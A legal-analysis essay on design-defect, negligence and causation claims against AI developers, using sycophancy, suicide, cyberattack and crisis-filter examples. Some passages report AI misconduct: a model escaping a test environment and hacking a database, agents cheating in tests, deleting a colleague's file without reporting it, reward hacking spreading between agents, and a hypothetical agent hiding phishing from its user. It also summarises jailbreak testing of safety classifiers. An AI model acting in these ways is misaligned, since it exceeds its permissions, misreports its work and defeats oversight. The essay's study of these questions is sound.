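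Legislators could settle the meaning of "design" by defining it. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define it to include the selection of training data, "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning", and unexpected behaviours that appear in the system. The man's lawyers could then treat the model's tendency to give in as part of its design. They would generally still have to prove a reasonable alternative, and a test could count as design without reducing any risk.

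### Bad training data as a manufacturing defect

Herbosch would take some of these cases out of design law, depending on how the "product" is defined. On a broad view, the product includes both the training process and the finished model, so the choice of data is part of the design. On a narrow view, it is only the set of weights and operations that turn an input into an output, and the data is more like a component used in manufacture. Bad data would then resemble the fuel oil in the whiskey, and the developer would be strictly liable for the result without the claimant having to propose a better design.

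Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law supports this treatment of data. In a shorter article, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he writes that harmful outputs usually count as design defects, but that poor training data could be "functionally equivalent" to a manufacturing defect. He argues on economic grounds, since the developer is generally best placed to prevent the harm and can spread the cost through its prices. He would make exceptions where a deployer knowingly accepted the risk, or where much of the system's benefit goes to people who neither make nor use it.

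Manufacturing defects usually affect particular units, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights. Ramakrishnan relies on this distinction, but it doesn't rule out a manufacturing defect in a model, since a contaminated vat can spoil every bottle filled from it. It seems more useful to ask whether the model departs from the developer's plan. Suppose the developer of the heart patient's model had decided to exclude online forums where people reinforce one another's delusions from the training data, but a faulty script let them in. The patient would have a plausible manufacturing claim. If the developer had included the forums on purpose, the data would match the plan, and he would have to argue that the design was defective.

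Herbosch also suggests a wider version of his proposal that covers "inadequate training" in general. This version could help the man even if the data was clean and the tendency came from post-training. But a court would need a standard for adequate training. If the standard is what a reasonable developer would have done, the man again has to compare the model's actual training with the training it should have had, which is close to proving an alternative design.

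### Release and human monitoring

A developer can release a model to some people and not others. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic released one powerful model only to selected parties at first, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure. A claimant could plead that another developer should have done the same. Restricting access doesn't fit the word "design" well, because the model is the same whoever receives it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a useful but dangerous unreleased model to someone plainly unfit to use it safely, when no effective safeguard against misuse exists; the developer's mistake there is its choice of recipient.

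Lawyers can bring other claims over mistakes like this. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Edelson PC lists negligent entrustment first and negligence second, ahead of defective design. Negligent entrustment is the claim an injured pedestrian might bring against someone who lent a car to an obviously drunk driver. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim for negligent undertaking, which concerns carelessness in a protective task the defendant has taken on. Neither negligent entrustment nor negligent undertaking requires proof that the product could have had a better design.

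Monitoring may involve both software and people. The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI let Adam's flagged conversations continue because it put continued engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). A rule that ended such conversations automatically would be a design change. But if the proper response was for an employee to read them and decide what to do, an employee's carelessness would not make ChatGPT defective. Ramakrishnan sees no plausible basis for a design claim when only people can do the monitoring.

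He also points out that the software and the staffing affect each other. A developer whose software raises many false alarms may need more staff to check them, and one with few staff may need better software. A jury deciding negligence can consider both together, but under the design test it would look only at the software.

Even fully automated monitoring can fall outside the product. Ramakrishnan describes a separate model that monitors all of a developer's services for misuse but never sends anything back to the models it monitors. He thinks it would be strained to call this monitor part of what the developer sold. If it missed an attack, the victims might have only a negligence claim, whereas they could also bring a product claim against an equally careful developer that had built the same monitor into the chatbot.

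Adding a negligence claim helps, but its wording matters. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court held that jurors who found no defect in a vehicle's design could not also find that the company had designed it negligently. A claim about careless reviewers concerns different conduct, so that reasoning should not bar it. But the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* labels its negligence claims "design defect" and "failure to warn", while Jane Doe's lawyers also plead negligence without any such label. Her wording leaves more room to argue about how OpenAI's staff behaved.

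### Harms that product liability does not reach

Product liability applies only to those who sell or otherwise commercially distribute products. Ramakrishnan uses this limit to show how people injured by a model could have no product liability claim, however badly the developer had designed it.

Theft is the clearest example. Suppose an employee steals the weights of an unreleased model and uses the model to kill people. The developer may have guarded the weights poorly, but it has not sold or distributed the model. The victims' families would have to sue in negligence, under which the owner of a dangerous thing is sometimes liable for what a thief does with it. Florida's highest court recognised such a duty in 2008 in a case about stolen anthrax. The families would be in the same position if a foreign government intercepted the weights on their way to an official laboratory for testing.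 OpenAI representatives, with armed security, have already carried a model's weights to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in locked metal briefcases, though for other purposes.

Developers also use models that no customer receives. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a contained testing environment and hacked another company's online database. Ramakrishnan gives a more everyday example. A developer uses an unreleased model to promote its chatbots on message boards, where the model confirms one man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product claim, although he might have had one if a chatbot sold to the public had written the same words.

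When a developer publishes a model's weights for free, whether the Third Restatement covers it may depend on its motives. The Restatement applies to businesses that give products away to promote some other commercial activity. A company that publishes a model to increase demand for something else it sells is arguably covered, and one that offers a free chatbot to attract paying subscribers probably is too. A developer with no commercial motive almost certainly is not. If its model persuaded a teenager to harm himself, he could sue only in negligence, even if a safer version would have cost nothing.

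In all these cases the injured person has to prove carelessness instead of an alternative design. The limit matters little for the suits over ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers to the public as a business, but much more for the disasters that people fear from stolen or unreleased models.

Courts could stretch the idea of distribution to cover publishing weights without a commercial motive, as some have already stretched it to cover leased goods. But everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, not only the maker, so Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who built a small public app on a downloaded model could owe damages for a flaw in the model. Exempting everyone who makes no money would protect the hobbyist, but it would also exempt the original developer. Courts would have to ask who was able to make the model safer, and Ramakrishnan thinks each such exception would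 make the law less predictable.

The AI LEAD Act would define a developer to include someone who builds a system for their own use, which could cover some internal models. But its rule on alternative designs refers to the time of "sale or distribution", so it is unclear how a court would apply that rule to a model that never left the company.

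## Showing that another design would have been safer and still useful

Nobody can predict exactly how different training will change a model, so a claimant needs results from a model that somebody has built and run. The results might come from an earlier version of the developer's model, a rival's model, a model trained on different data, or the same model with a filter added.

### The developer's own earlier version

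On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

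Anyone whom the update harmed that weekend would have good evidence that an alternative was feasible. The earlier version existed before the injury, the public had already been using it, and OpenAI could switch back to it in a day. (Whether a jury may hear about a company's later improvements is a separate dispute, but an older model is not a later improvement.)

The evidence that the earlier version was safer is weaker. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI gives no figure for how often either version flattered people, so the claimant's expert would have to run both on the same conversations and count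 the flattering responses.

OpenAI could also argue that going back would have lost improvements, since it had designed the update to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The claimant might respond that OpenAI could have kept the update but left out a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI suspects this reward helped weaken the main signal that had limited sycophancy. But each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and OpenAI thinks the changes may have caused the harm together, so leaving one out might not have been enough. Finding out would require training the model again without the reward.

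The Raines can make little use of this episode, because Adam died earlier that month and the model OpenAI restored may have been close to the one they call defective.

### A rival's model

A claimant can also point to a similar product already on sale, and published safety tests make candidates easy to find. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests covers cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks themselves, for example by running commands on a computer. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which each model cheated. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

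OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) puts the rate at 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Suppose Gemini 3.8 Flash deleted a company's files in this way and the company sued Google. The company's lawyers could tell the jury that a rival's agent cheated almost eighty times less often. Google would then struggle to argue that a useful agent has to cheat often, but it could still say that it did not know how to do better. Any carmaker could study a MacPherson strut by taking one apart, but OpenAI does not publish full details of how it makes its models. The rival's low score is therefore good evidence that somebody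 could build such an agent, but weaker evidence that Google could. Gemini 4 Neon would be a better comparison if Google already knew how to build it when it released 3.8 Flash. The company's lawyers would also have to compare price, speed and general ability. Google's Flash models have usually been its cheaper and faster ones, and a customer who needs a cheap model may not accept an expensive one as a substitute.

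Some evidence suggests that developers can control cheating by their models. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its tests of what models can do (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report, gives the July 2026 results for five models, each tested in 475 runs of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 runs and its GPT-5.6 Sol in 60, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8 per cent, or about 37 runs. The institute thinks that cheating depends heavily on training techniques as well as on ability, which helps claimants because developers choose how to train their models.

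But a difference of seven runs between two OpenAI models could easily be chance, and the companies' ranking differed between tests. Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in the institute's tests, but in Gray Swan's tests, which covered newer models and different tasks, OpenAI's newest model cheated less than Anthropic's.

An agent's score when it works alone may also not predict how it behaves in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. Among those that saw a teammate get away with it, 94 per cent cheated. If the company's files disappeared while several agents were working together, Google's lawyers could argue that the rival's agents might have behaved just as badly. To answer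 that argument, the company would need a test that resembled its own accident.

Gray Swan's results could also understate the danger. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such a model is more worrying where the stakes are higher. InternetUA mentions supporting Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

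A percentage counts a deleted file the same as a harmless shortcut. Rane (2024) argues in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the kind of mistake an AI system makes matters as well as the number of mistakes. Her argument is about consumer expectations, but it applies equally to B < PL, because L is the size of the loss. An agent that takes harmless shortcuts in 8 per cent of runs may be safer than one that destroys files in 1 per cent.

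The rival's model must also be safer overall, and cheating is only one danger. Gray Swan scores other dangers separately, including sycophancy and help with chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Gemini 4 Neon on cheating and on both weapons tests, so a claimant would have no difficulty with that pair. A claimant might have difficulty with other pairs if the model that cheats less is more dangerous in another way.

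### Different training data

Two versions of the same model that differ in one respect are much clearer evidence than two rivals' models, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to know what made one safer. The Chinese developer Moonshot produced two such versions before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in late 2026.

Moonshot found that its model got better at breaking into software as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security-related material from two later stages of training and kept the general programming tasks. It then used recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux to test a version with the material and one without it. Each version received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing. The version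 with the material succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the version without it succeeded on 81.0 per cent.

If a criminal used another developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could cite Moonshot's result as evidence that a developer can remove such material and still sell a good programming model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model scored 65.7 per cent on a public test of coding agents, against 66.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

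The result is less helpful on safety, because the change stopped only about one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and a criminal who fails can try again. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, scored only 33.3 per cent on the hacking test, so keeping it on sale instead would have hindered criminals far more. But K3 is also worse at ordinary work, scoring about 56 per cent on the company's test of long programming tasks, compared with 61 per cent for its successor.

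Moonshot also used a private test, and Maier notes that outsiders cannot check the comparison. Anyone can examine published weights, but the hospital's expert would need the version that Moonshot did not release.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed dangerous material much earlier. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents late in training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing that training required.

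The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on the targeted biology and equally well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried training them on the missing material. Several hundred steps of retraining can usually undo the protections that developers add after pretraining, but these models substantially resisted it for as many as 10,000 steps.

This would be strong evidence in a claim over a model with published weights, where the developer cannot keep a filter in place. The researchers built the alternative, measured its drawbacks and compared it with an otherwise similar model. A defendant would reply that Kimi K3 is about four hundred times larger, and that answering multiple-choice questions about biology is very different from building a weapon. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation.

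The method also probably wouldn't work for every kind of harm. Moonshot's cuts may have achieved less partly because they were made after the model had already learned a great deal, and partly because hacking skill develops from programming skill. A chatbot needs hardly any specialist facts to encourage a suicidal teenager, so there may be no distinct body of text for a developer to remove.

### An added filter

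Filters are the easiest alternative to test, because engineers can switch them on and off without changing the model. Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, trained filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on 5,000 ordinary conversations, the first generation raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

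In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) recruited people to look for ways round these filters. The team counted a method as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 queries to a first-generation system, and two in 226,000 queries to a new classifier that judged each answer together with the question that prompted it. The rate for the new classifier was about half as high, although a figure based on two discoveries is uncertain.

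The new classifier needed about 50 per cent more computing than the old system, so the team added a first check that needs little computing and uses the model's internal calculations. Only suspicious conversations go on to a second check, which needs more. The finished system used one-fortieth as much computing as the new classifier and flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic in a trial. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single method that got full answers to all eight questions.

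Someone injured in a chemical attack could use these results against a developer that had released a similar model without a filter. They are good evidence that filtering was feasible and cheap by January 2026 and would rarely inconvenience ordinary users, but weaker evidence of how many attacks it would prevent. A determined attacker can keep trying, and experts outside the bounty programme defeated an intermediate version with substantial effort and automated tools.

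These would help the Raines less. Few people have an innocent reason to want detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. Conversations about suicide are far more common, and they involve nurses, novelists, bereaved parents and people who feel better after talking. A filter for dangerous conversations about suicide would probably make more mistakes than Anthropic's filter does, and nobody could say how many without testing it.

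### One change and many uses

A car seat does much the same job for every driver, but people use a general-purpose model to write software, study for exams, draft complaints and talk about grief. Retraining it to prevent one harm can affect all of these uses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default personality could suit everyone, and that even a desirable quality such as supportiveness could have unintended side effects.

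Some of the losses are easy to miss. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in *unrelated* abilities, but a model that has never read about dangerous viruses is presumably less help to a vaccine researcher. Moonshot has a similar reason not to remove more of its model's hacking ability. Maier reports that the company argues open models help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. A change that makes it harder for criminals to break into hospital computers might therefore also make it harder for hospital staff to find security flaws in them.

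A safeguard can also injure people. If ChatGPT ended every conversation that mentioned suicide, some users would turn to a friend or a doctor, but others might have nobody else and be in greater danger. Ford similarly argued that stiffer car seats could injure people, but it could crash-test the seats at different speeds. Researchers could not ethically cut off suicidal users at random to see how many died.

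Lost usefulness is also hard to measure. OpenAI tested its April update with the obvious method, giving people two versions to see which they preferred, and the results helped to mislead it. When the alleged danger is that a model tells users what they want to hear, their preference for the version without a safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard makes the model less useful. A test of whether users could still finish their work with the safeguard in place would be more convincing.

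### An invented crisis filter

In this hypothetical example, a chatbot causes 40 serious injuries a year among users in crisis. Each injury causes a loss of $5 million, for a total of $200 million. A crisis filter would prevent 60 per cent of the injuries, or 24 a year, avoiding $120 million in losses (PL).

The filter would cost $50 million a year (B). Computing accounts for $10 million. The other $40 million is lost usefulness, because the filter would wrongly interrupt 10 million harmless conversations, each worth $4 to the user. Since $50 million is less than $120 million, a design without the filter fails the test.

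The developer can read the computing cost off a bill, but the $4 is little better than a guess. The result changes as that guess rises:

| Value of each interrupted conversation | Lost usefulness | Total cost (B) | Losses avoided (PL) | Does omitting the filter fail the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $40 million | $50 million | $120 million | Yes |
| $8 | $80 million | $90 million | $120 million | Yes |
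| $11 | $110 million | $120 million | $120 million | No, because the two are equal |
| $15 | $150 million | $160 million | $120 million | No |

Jurors would therefore have to decide whether an interrupted conversation is worth more or less than $11, and it is not obvious what evidence would help them.

The filter's accuracy matters just as much. If the chatbot handles 20 billion conversations a year, 10 million mistaken interruptions is a rate of 0.05 per cent, the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer system flagged. The first-generation system's rate of 0.38 per cent would mean 76 million interruptions. At $4 each, the lost usefulness would come to $304 million, and the developer would win easily. The result changes at just under 0.14 per cent, so a year's progress in filtering could make a chatbot defective for lacking a filter that was previously reasonable to leave out.

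The claimant has more room for error on how well the filter works. At a cost of $50 million, it has to prevent more than ten injuries, so her expert could estimate 24, be wrong by half, and still be right about the design. But if the filter also caused 14 new injuries by cutting people off, the net saving would be ten injuries, or $50 million, and she would lose. (She must separately prove that it would have prevented her own injury, which these totals cannot establish.)

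### The single change or the whole model

Suppose the same chatbot gives its users $20 billion of benefit a year. That is a hundred times the cost of the injuries, so a jury that weighed the whole model would approve the design with or without the filter. Under that test, developers of more useful models could design them more carelessly. Weighing only the single change avoids this problem. It is the better approach wherever a claimant can identify a change, as long as the jury counts the change's effects on every use, not only on the one that led to the injury.

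It can still mislead when different claimants propose different changes. Suppose a second safeguard would also cost $50 million and prevent 60 per cent of whatever injuries remained. On its own, it would be as worthwhile as the crisis filter. But with the filter in place, only 16 injuries would remain, and the second safeguard would prevent an average of 9.6 of them, worth $48 million, which is less than it would cost. A developer with neither safeguard could lose to two claimants in two courts, to one for omitting the filter and to the other for omitting the second safeguard, although a reasonable developer would have adopted only one.

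Experts should test a proposed safeguard alongside those the developer already had, especially given OpenAI's experience with changes that looked harmless separately. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) would have courts examine an AI system's "safety architecture" as a proxy for the standard of care. Judging the safeguards together is sensible because they work as a set, but a claimant under section 2(b) would still have to name an improvement.

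Even when nobody knows of a safer version, California's test lets a jury compare the model's total benefits with its total risks. A model with benefits of $20 billion and injuries of $200 million would pass, even if its developer could not control it and bore the burden of proof. Critics of the alternative-design requirement might have hoped that the comparison would catch such a model. As with the "Black Talon" bullets, the claimant's best chance may depend on how the court describes the product. A general-purpose model has enormous benefits, but the risks could much more easily outweigh the benefits of offering it to lonely teenagers as a late-night confidant.

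## Showing that the other design would have prevented the injury

The hypothetical crisis filter would prevent 24 of the chatbot's 40 injuries a year, so 16 people would still be injured with it in place. Those 16 should lose their claims even if a jury finds the chatbot defective for lacking the filter. A claimant has to show that the design defect caused her own injury, which usually means showing that the injury would not have happened without the defect.

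A plaintiff must prove that the other design would have prevented the injury, not just that the product contributed to it. In 1989 a naval hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum dose of Danocrine, a drug prescribed for her infertility. She took the overdose for a month, developed a rare and fatal lung disease, and died in 1991. Calabresi (1998), in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, explained that her husband had to prove both that the drug caused the disease and that the excess dose did. If the normal dose would have made her just as ill, the hospital's mistake made no difference. Similarly, a family might prove that conversations with a chatbot led to a suicide and still lose because they cannot show that the missing safeguard would have prevented it.

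In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) observes that scholars of AI liability have largely avoided causation because it is so hard to tell whether an AI system caused a particular accident.

### Why the link is hard to prove

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe reply one time and a dangerous one the next. If ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can say it is for a novel, start a new conversation or try another company's chatbot. A suicidal user may also have been ill for years before using a chatbot, as OpenAI alleges Adam Raine had been.

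*Self-Proving Causation* (Abraham, 2013) collects several older cases in which courts dealt with similar doubts. In 1920 a federal appeals court rejected a claim over a barge captain who fell overboard and drowned. The barge should have carried life buoys, but nobody could show that one would have been within reach, or that he was still on the surface when someone could have thrown it. In a case twenty years later, shipmates had tried to save a man who drowned, but their equipment was poor. That claim survived because people had been there with time to help. A family suing over a chatbot would want similar evidence, perhaps that a parent was at home and would have acted on an alert.

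In another of Abraham's cases, a cruise passenger slipped in a bath that had some adhesive strips, but too few. She lost because she could not show that her feet had been on a bare patch. Most large developers already use some safeguards, so many claimants will be in her position. They will have to show that the existing safeguards did not cover their conversation and that the extra one would have.

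### Sixty per cent and forty per cent

Suppose nobody knows anything about the 40 victims except that the filter would have saved 24 of them. Each victim can say that the filter would more likely than not have saved her, because her chance of being saved was 60 per cent.

Now suppose the filter would prevent only 40 per cent of the injuries, or 16 a year. It would still cost $50 million and would avoid $80 million in losses, at $5 million per injury, so leaving it out still fails the test. But there is only a 40 per cent chance that the filter would have prevented any given victim's injury, so on these figures alone all 40 victims would lose their claims.

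The general rule is simple. If *R* is the risk without the filter and *r* the risk with it, the share of injuries that the filter would have prevented is

(R − r) / R.

This is more than half only if R is more than twice r. Leaving out the 60 per cent filter multiplies the risk by 2.5, and leaving out the 40 per cent filter multiplies it by about 1.7.

A developer that understood this could omit the weaker filter every year, save $50 million and pay nothing. Abraham uses Saul Levmore's term "recurring miss" for this problem, in which a company keeps causing a certain proportion of the injuries but no individual can prove that hers is one of them. A developer that omits the stronger filter can instead pay too much. If all 40 victims win, it pays $200 million for leaving out a filter that would have avoided $120 million in harm.

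The victims with a 60 per cent chance cannot be sure of winning either. Gentry (2022) says judges are uncomfortable with statistical evidence and criticises the inconsistent rules they have built on arbitrary thresholds. Gentry proposes that jurors start with the general figure and adjust it to the facts of the case.

### Replaying the conversation

For a chatbot, the best way to make that adjustment may be to run the claimant's saved conversation through the proposed safeguard. Suppose the 40 per cent filter recognises half of all dangerous conversations, and an interruption saves 80 per cent of the users it reaches. An expert tests the 40 victims' conversations and finds that the filter reacts in time to 20 of them. Each of those 20 would have had an 80 per cent chance of being saved, so they can now win. The filter would not have helped the other 20, so they should lose.

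Replays can also help developers. If the 60 per cent filter detects three-quarters of the conversations and saves the same proportion of users, replays will show that it would have missed ten victims who could otherwise have relied on the average.

A filter is fairly easy to test because the conversation would have been the same up to the point where the filter stepped in. A retrained model is harder to test because the user's second message responded to the original model's first reply. Once the new model answers differently, the rest of the transcript no longer shows how the conversation would have gone. An expert could still give both models the conversation up to the crucial message and have each answer it 200 times. If the original gave a dangerous reply 140 times and the alternative 20 times, that would be good evidence that the alternative was less likely to reply dangerously at that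 point, but it wouldn't show what the user would have done after reading the reply.

The 80 per cent in the example is therefore the weakest figure. Lawyers would need evidence from a person's doctors and family, and evidence of how he had reacted to earlier refusals, to apply it to him. The developer might argue that he belongs with users who had ignored several crisis messages, few of whom would respond to another. Abraham calls this the "reference class" problem and notes that the law has no general principles for choosing the class. In one of his examples, a man died after falling on badly maintained stairs. The defendant won after evidence emerged that the man had been walking backwards and had poor circulation in his legs.

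### When a criminal uses the model

In 1999, a masked gunman entered the dormitory room of Hollie Williams, a student in New York state, and assaulted her and her roommate. The college had left one entrance unlocked and possibly unguarded. In *Williams v. Utica College of Syracuse University*, Calabresi (2006) accepted that a jury could find the attack foreseeable and the college careless. Williams still lost because nobody ever identified the man, who might have been a student, and a guarded door would not have kept a student out. Insiders had committed nearly all the related crimes on campus in the previous five years.

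A hospital suing over a cyberattack could have more to prove than Williams did. It has to show that the attacker used the defendant's model, that a safer version would have stopped him, and that he would not have succeeded with another tool. Moonshot's removal of hacking material prevented only about one in ten successful attacks. If another developer had failed to make a similar change, there would be roughly a 10 per cent chance that the change would have protected any particular victim, and less if the attacker could try again.

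The first step is easier when there are records. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer offering a model through an API can log what users do, whereas if it publishes the weights, victims may be unable to show which model the attacker used. The causation requirement therefore favors developers that choose the riskier kind of release. He thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury can count the decision to publish the weights against the developer.

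Victims must also prove proximate cause. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause* explains that courts generally require the injury to have been foreseeable, and that some make special exceptions when a third party is involved. This requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds. Under the Second Restatement, which Ramakrishnan cites, a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it made that crime likely. Developers build filters to block weapons instructions because they expect some people to request them, so a developer that left out such a filter could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the request.

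### Weil's argument and Ramakrishnan's reply

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks many fault-based claims will fail because claimants must connect a specific failing to the injury. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) argues that a claimant must identify a reasonable step, other than not building the system, that would have prevented her injury. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to send phishing emails and steal identities, and hides this from the user. The victims would have to prove that the developer left out a specific precaution that would have protected them, which Weil says "may not be possible". In testimony to Rhode Island's legislature, Weil (2025) added that courts will probably look for a well-established safety practice,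 although leading experts think making future systems safe will take major breakthroughs.

His argument is strongest when the developer's fault was a lack of testing. The heart patient, for example, must show that the developer would have acted on the results of longer tests, that its fix would have worked in his conversation, and that he would then have kept taking his pills. If each of these is 75 per cent likely once the ones before it have happened, the chance of all three is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 per cent, so he loses. In a design claim he doesn't have to prove the first step, because he compares the model with one that already had the fix. If the two remaining steps are each 75 per cent likely in the same way, his chance is about 56 per cent.

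Weil would instead make developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to identify the missing precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would otherwise shut out a whole category of deserving claimants. He adds that jurors usually decide fault and causation together in a single verdict, so a claimant with strong evidence of fault can expect some leeway on causation. In one 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a crewman last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The court awarded full damages, although nobody could say whether a search would have found him.

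Each of Ramakrishnan's precedents deals with a different kind of doubt, and some fit AI cases much better than others.

When a company failed to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the claimant would have followed a proper warning. This *heeding presumption* would help someone who says that a chatbot should have warned him about its medical advice. It might also help a family argue that their son would have responded to a crisis message, but the developer could answer with evidence that he had dismissed several. The presumption cannot establish that a filter would have detected that he was in crisis.

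*Zuchowicz* goes further. If an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. Abraham traces the idea to an 1885 case about a woman who fell on a railway station's unlit stairs. The Louisiana court held that her claim could succeed even though she might have fallen in good light, because the railway's negligence "greatly multiplies the chances" of an accident. He contrasts unlit stairs with speeding, which makes many kinds of accident more likely and so is weak evidence of what caused any one of them. By that reasoning, a jury could more easily infer causation from a missing crisis filter, which makes a particular kind of harm more likely, than from a general failure to test.

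Abraham also thinks the inference is weak where a precaution was required only because it was cheap and the possible harm severe. The 40 per cent filter is such a precaution, and leaving it out raises the risk of injury but less than doubles it. *Zuchowicz* also differs because nobody knew how much the overdose had increased the danger, and an expert testified that it had caused the disease. A jury can resolve that sort of uncertainty in the claimant's favour. It is much harder to justify finding that the filter would more likely than not have prevented the injury when the only evidence puts the chance at 40 per cent. In Abraham's view, the case also doesn't shift the burden of persuasion to the defendant.

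The market-share cases concern a different problem, that of identifying the manufacturer. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy often could not tell which company had made the pills, so in 1980 the California Supreme Court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Ramakrishnan considers the asbestos cases more important in practice, because courts loosened the rules for workers who could not prove that any one manufacturer's asbestos had caused their cancer. These precedents might help a user who had confided in three similar chatbots, or the victims of an attacker who had used one of several models. But models vary in how dangerous they are, unlike the DES pills, which all contained the same drug. Even if a jury knew which company had made the model, it would still have to decide whether a filter would have helped.

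*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a 1970 California case, may be the best precedent for cases where evidence is missing. The hotel had failed to provide a lifeguard, who might have been able to testify about how the victims drowned, so the court required the hotel to prove that this failure did not cause the deaths. A developer that failed to monitor dangerous conversations could be in a similar position, since monitoring might have both prevented the harm and produced the missing record. The reasoning is less helpful where the full conversation survives and the doubt is about how the user would have behaved under the other design.

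Ramakrishnan is right that Weil underrates what courts are willing to do, and more claims will probably reach a jury than Weil expects. But the precedents mostly help claimants when the chance that the safeguard would have prevented the injury is unknown, and they do much less for a claimant whose own expert has measured that chance at 40 per cent.

### Paying for a lost chance

Medical malpractice cases can raise the same difficulty. In *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, Simons imagines a delayed cancer diagnosis that raises a patient's risk of death from 30 to 45 per cent. Of every 100 such patients, 45 die, but 30 would have died anyway. The delay therefore caused only a third of the deaths, so every family loses under the ordinary rule. Some courts instead let families recover damages for the lost chance of survival, as Washington's highest court did in 1983.

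A court that applied this idea to the crisis filter could award each victim a share of her loss equal to the chance that the filter would have saved her:

| Injuries the filter would prevent | Losses it would avoid | Total damages if each victim must show "more likely than not" | Total damages in proportion to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | $80 million | $0 | $80 million |
| 60 per cent | $120 million | $200 million | $120 million |

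With proportional damages, the developer pays for exactly the harm the filter would have prevented, so a $50 million filter is worth installing in both cases.

The court would have to choose the right measure of the lost chance. Abraham notes that lost-chance damages normally reflect the fall in the patient's chance of survival, which is 15 percentage points in Simons's example, although the probability that the delay caused a given death is one-third. The two measures could differ far more for a chatbot. If 4,000 users a year are in crisis and 40 come to harm, each of the 4,000 starts with a 1 per cent risk, which the weaker filter would cut to 0.6 per cent. Damages for that lost 0.4 of a percentage point would be $20,000 for each injured user, or $800,000 in all. The table avoids such low damages only because it uses the 40 per cent chance that the filter would have saved someone who did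 come to harm.

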